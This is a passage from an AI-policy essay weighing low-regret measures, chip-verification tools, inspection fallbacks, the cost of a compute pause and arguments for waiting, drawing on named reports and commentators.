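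In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues say they are unsure whether the benefits of a slowdown would outweigh its drawbacks. They want measures that would be cheap or useful even if automated AI research proves harmless, and that avoid creating a regulator that someone could easily misuse. They fear that, without preparation, a crisis would lead to cruder measures, such as a broad ban on data centres.

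Their programme is also political. It would tighten export controls to extend the American lead over China while preparing verification measures with China. The lead might give Washington bargaining power, but Chinese officials could reasonably suspect that American monitoring tools are also meant to give the United States an advantage. Companies would also help design instruments that might later constrain them. In *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful* (2026), Taylor, the founder of CAISI, calls instead for public, standardised tests, which more people could examine for bias. He now runs an AI company, so he too may have a commercial interest in how the tests develop.

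Another conclusion is that governments should accept more intrusive inspection until the tools exist. Barnett describes two fallbacks, in which states either show inspectors everything that runs on their chips or, as a last resort, switch the chips off and let inspectors from rival states confirm it. A restriction is therefore still possible without the technology, but it is more burdensome.

Heim and Koessler's prices work out at about $1 per hour for an H100. At that rate, idling all 20.2 million chips in Epoch AI's count for a year would cost about $177 billion in lost computing. If only a tenth of that time would have gone to permitted inference, verification tools that let it continue would save nearly $18 billion a year, about 200 times the budget proposed for CAISI. This is a rough figure, since many of the chips are faster than an H100 and prices would change during a pause. It still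 suggests that spending on verification would be worthwhile for anyone who thinks a pause is even slightly likely.

A third response is to wait, and Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part II)*, a newsletter essay from early 2026, makes a serious case for it. The essay acknowledges that the public relies on faith in AI companies and that no standards govern the safety or security of frontier models. It still opposes imposing such standards for now, because policymakers probably could not design good ones. That is a reason to avoid writing detailed rules in haste, but not to leave officials without the information and expertise to write better ones later.

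Waiting also does harm that governments may be unable to undo. Barnett rates 15 developments that could end their ability to restrain AI. He considers the subversion of chip monitoring and states' refusal to accept verification reversible. But he thinks progress in training methods and the creation of a catastrophically dangerous model are almost impossible to reverse, partly because nobody can prove to a rival that every copy is gone. A government that delays all restrictions until its instruments are perfect could therefore be too late to prevent the developments it wanted to stop.

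Missing technology does not explain most of the delay in the United States. Wiblin reports in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* that four in five Americans want to keep AI safety rules even if they slow development. Better power meters would not change President Trump's Executive Order 14409, which, The Standard notes, rules out mandatory licensing before new models are released.

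Amodei raises both kinds of objection. Common Dreams quotes him as calling a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". Reliable verification would address the first objection and ease his fear that authoritarian states would get ahead. It would not change his belief that companies can build AI safely and that its benefits are worth pursuing. Someone whose real objection is that a pause is undesirable should defend that view directly, since no technical tool could resolve that objection.

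People who say the technology isn't ready can show that they mean it by supporting funding for the tools and stating what performance would satisfy them. Otherwise they can keep raising the requirement, and research can take the place of a decision, as it partly did during decades of argument over underground nuclear tests. A legislature could prevent this by setting a date for a restriction to begin and naming the cruder check that will apply if better ones aren't available. If that check is an inspector confirming that the chips are switched off, AI companies will have a strong reason to get the meters working in time.
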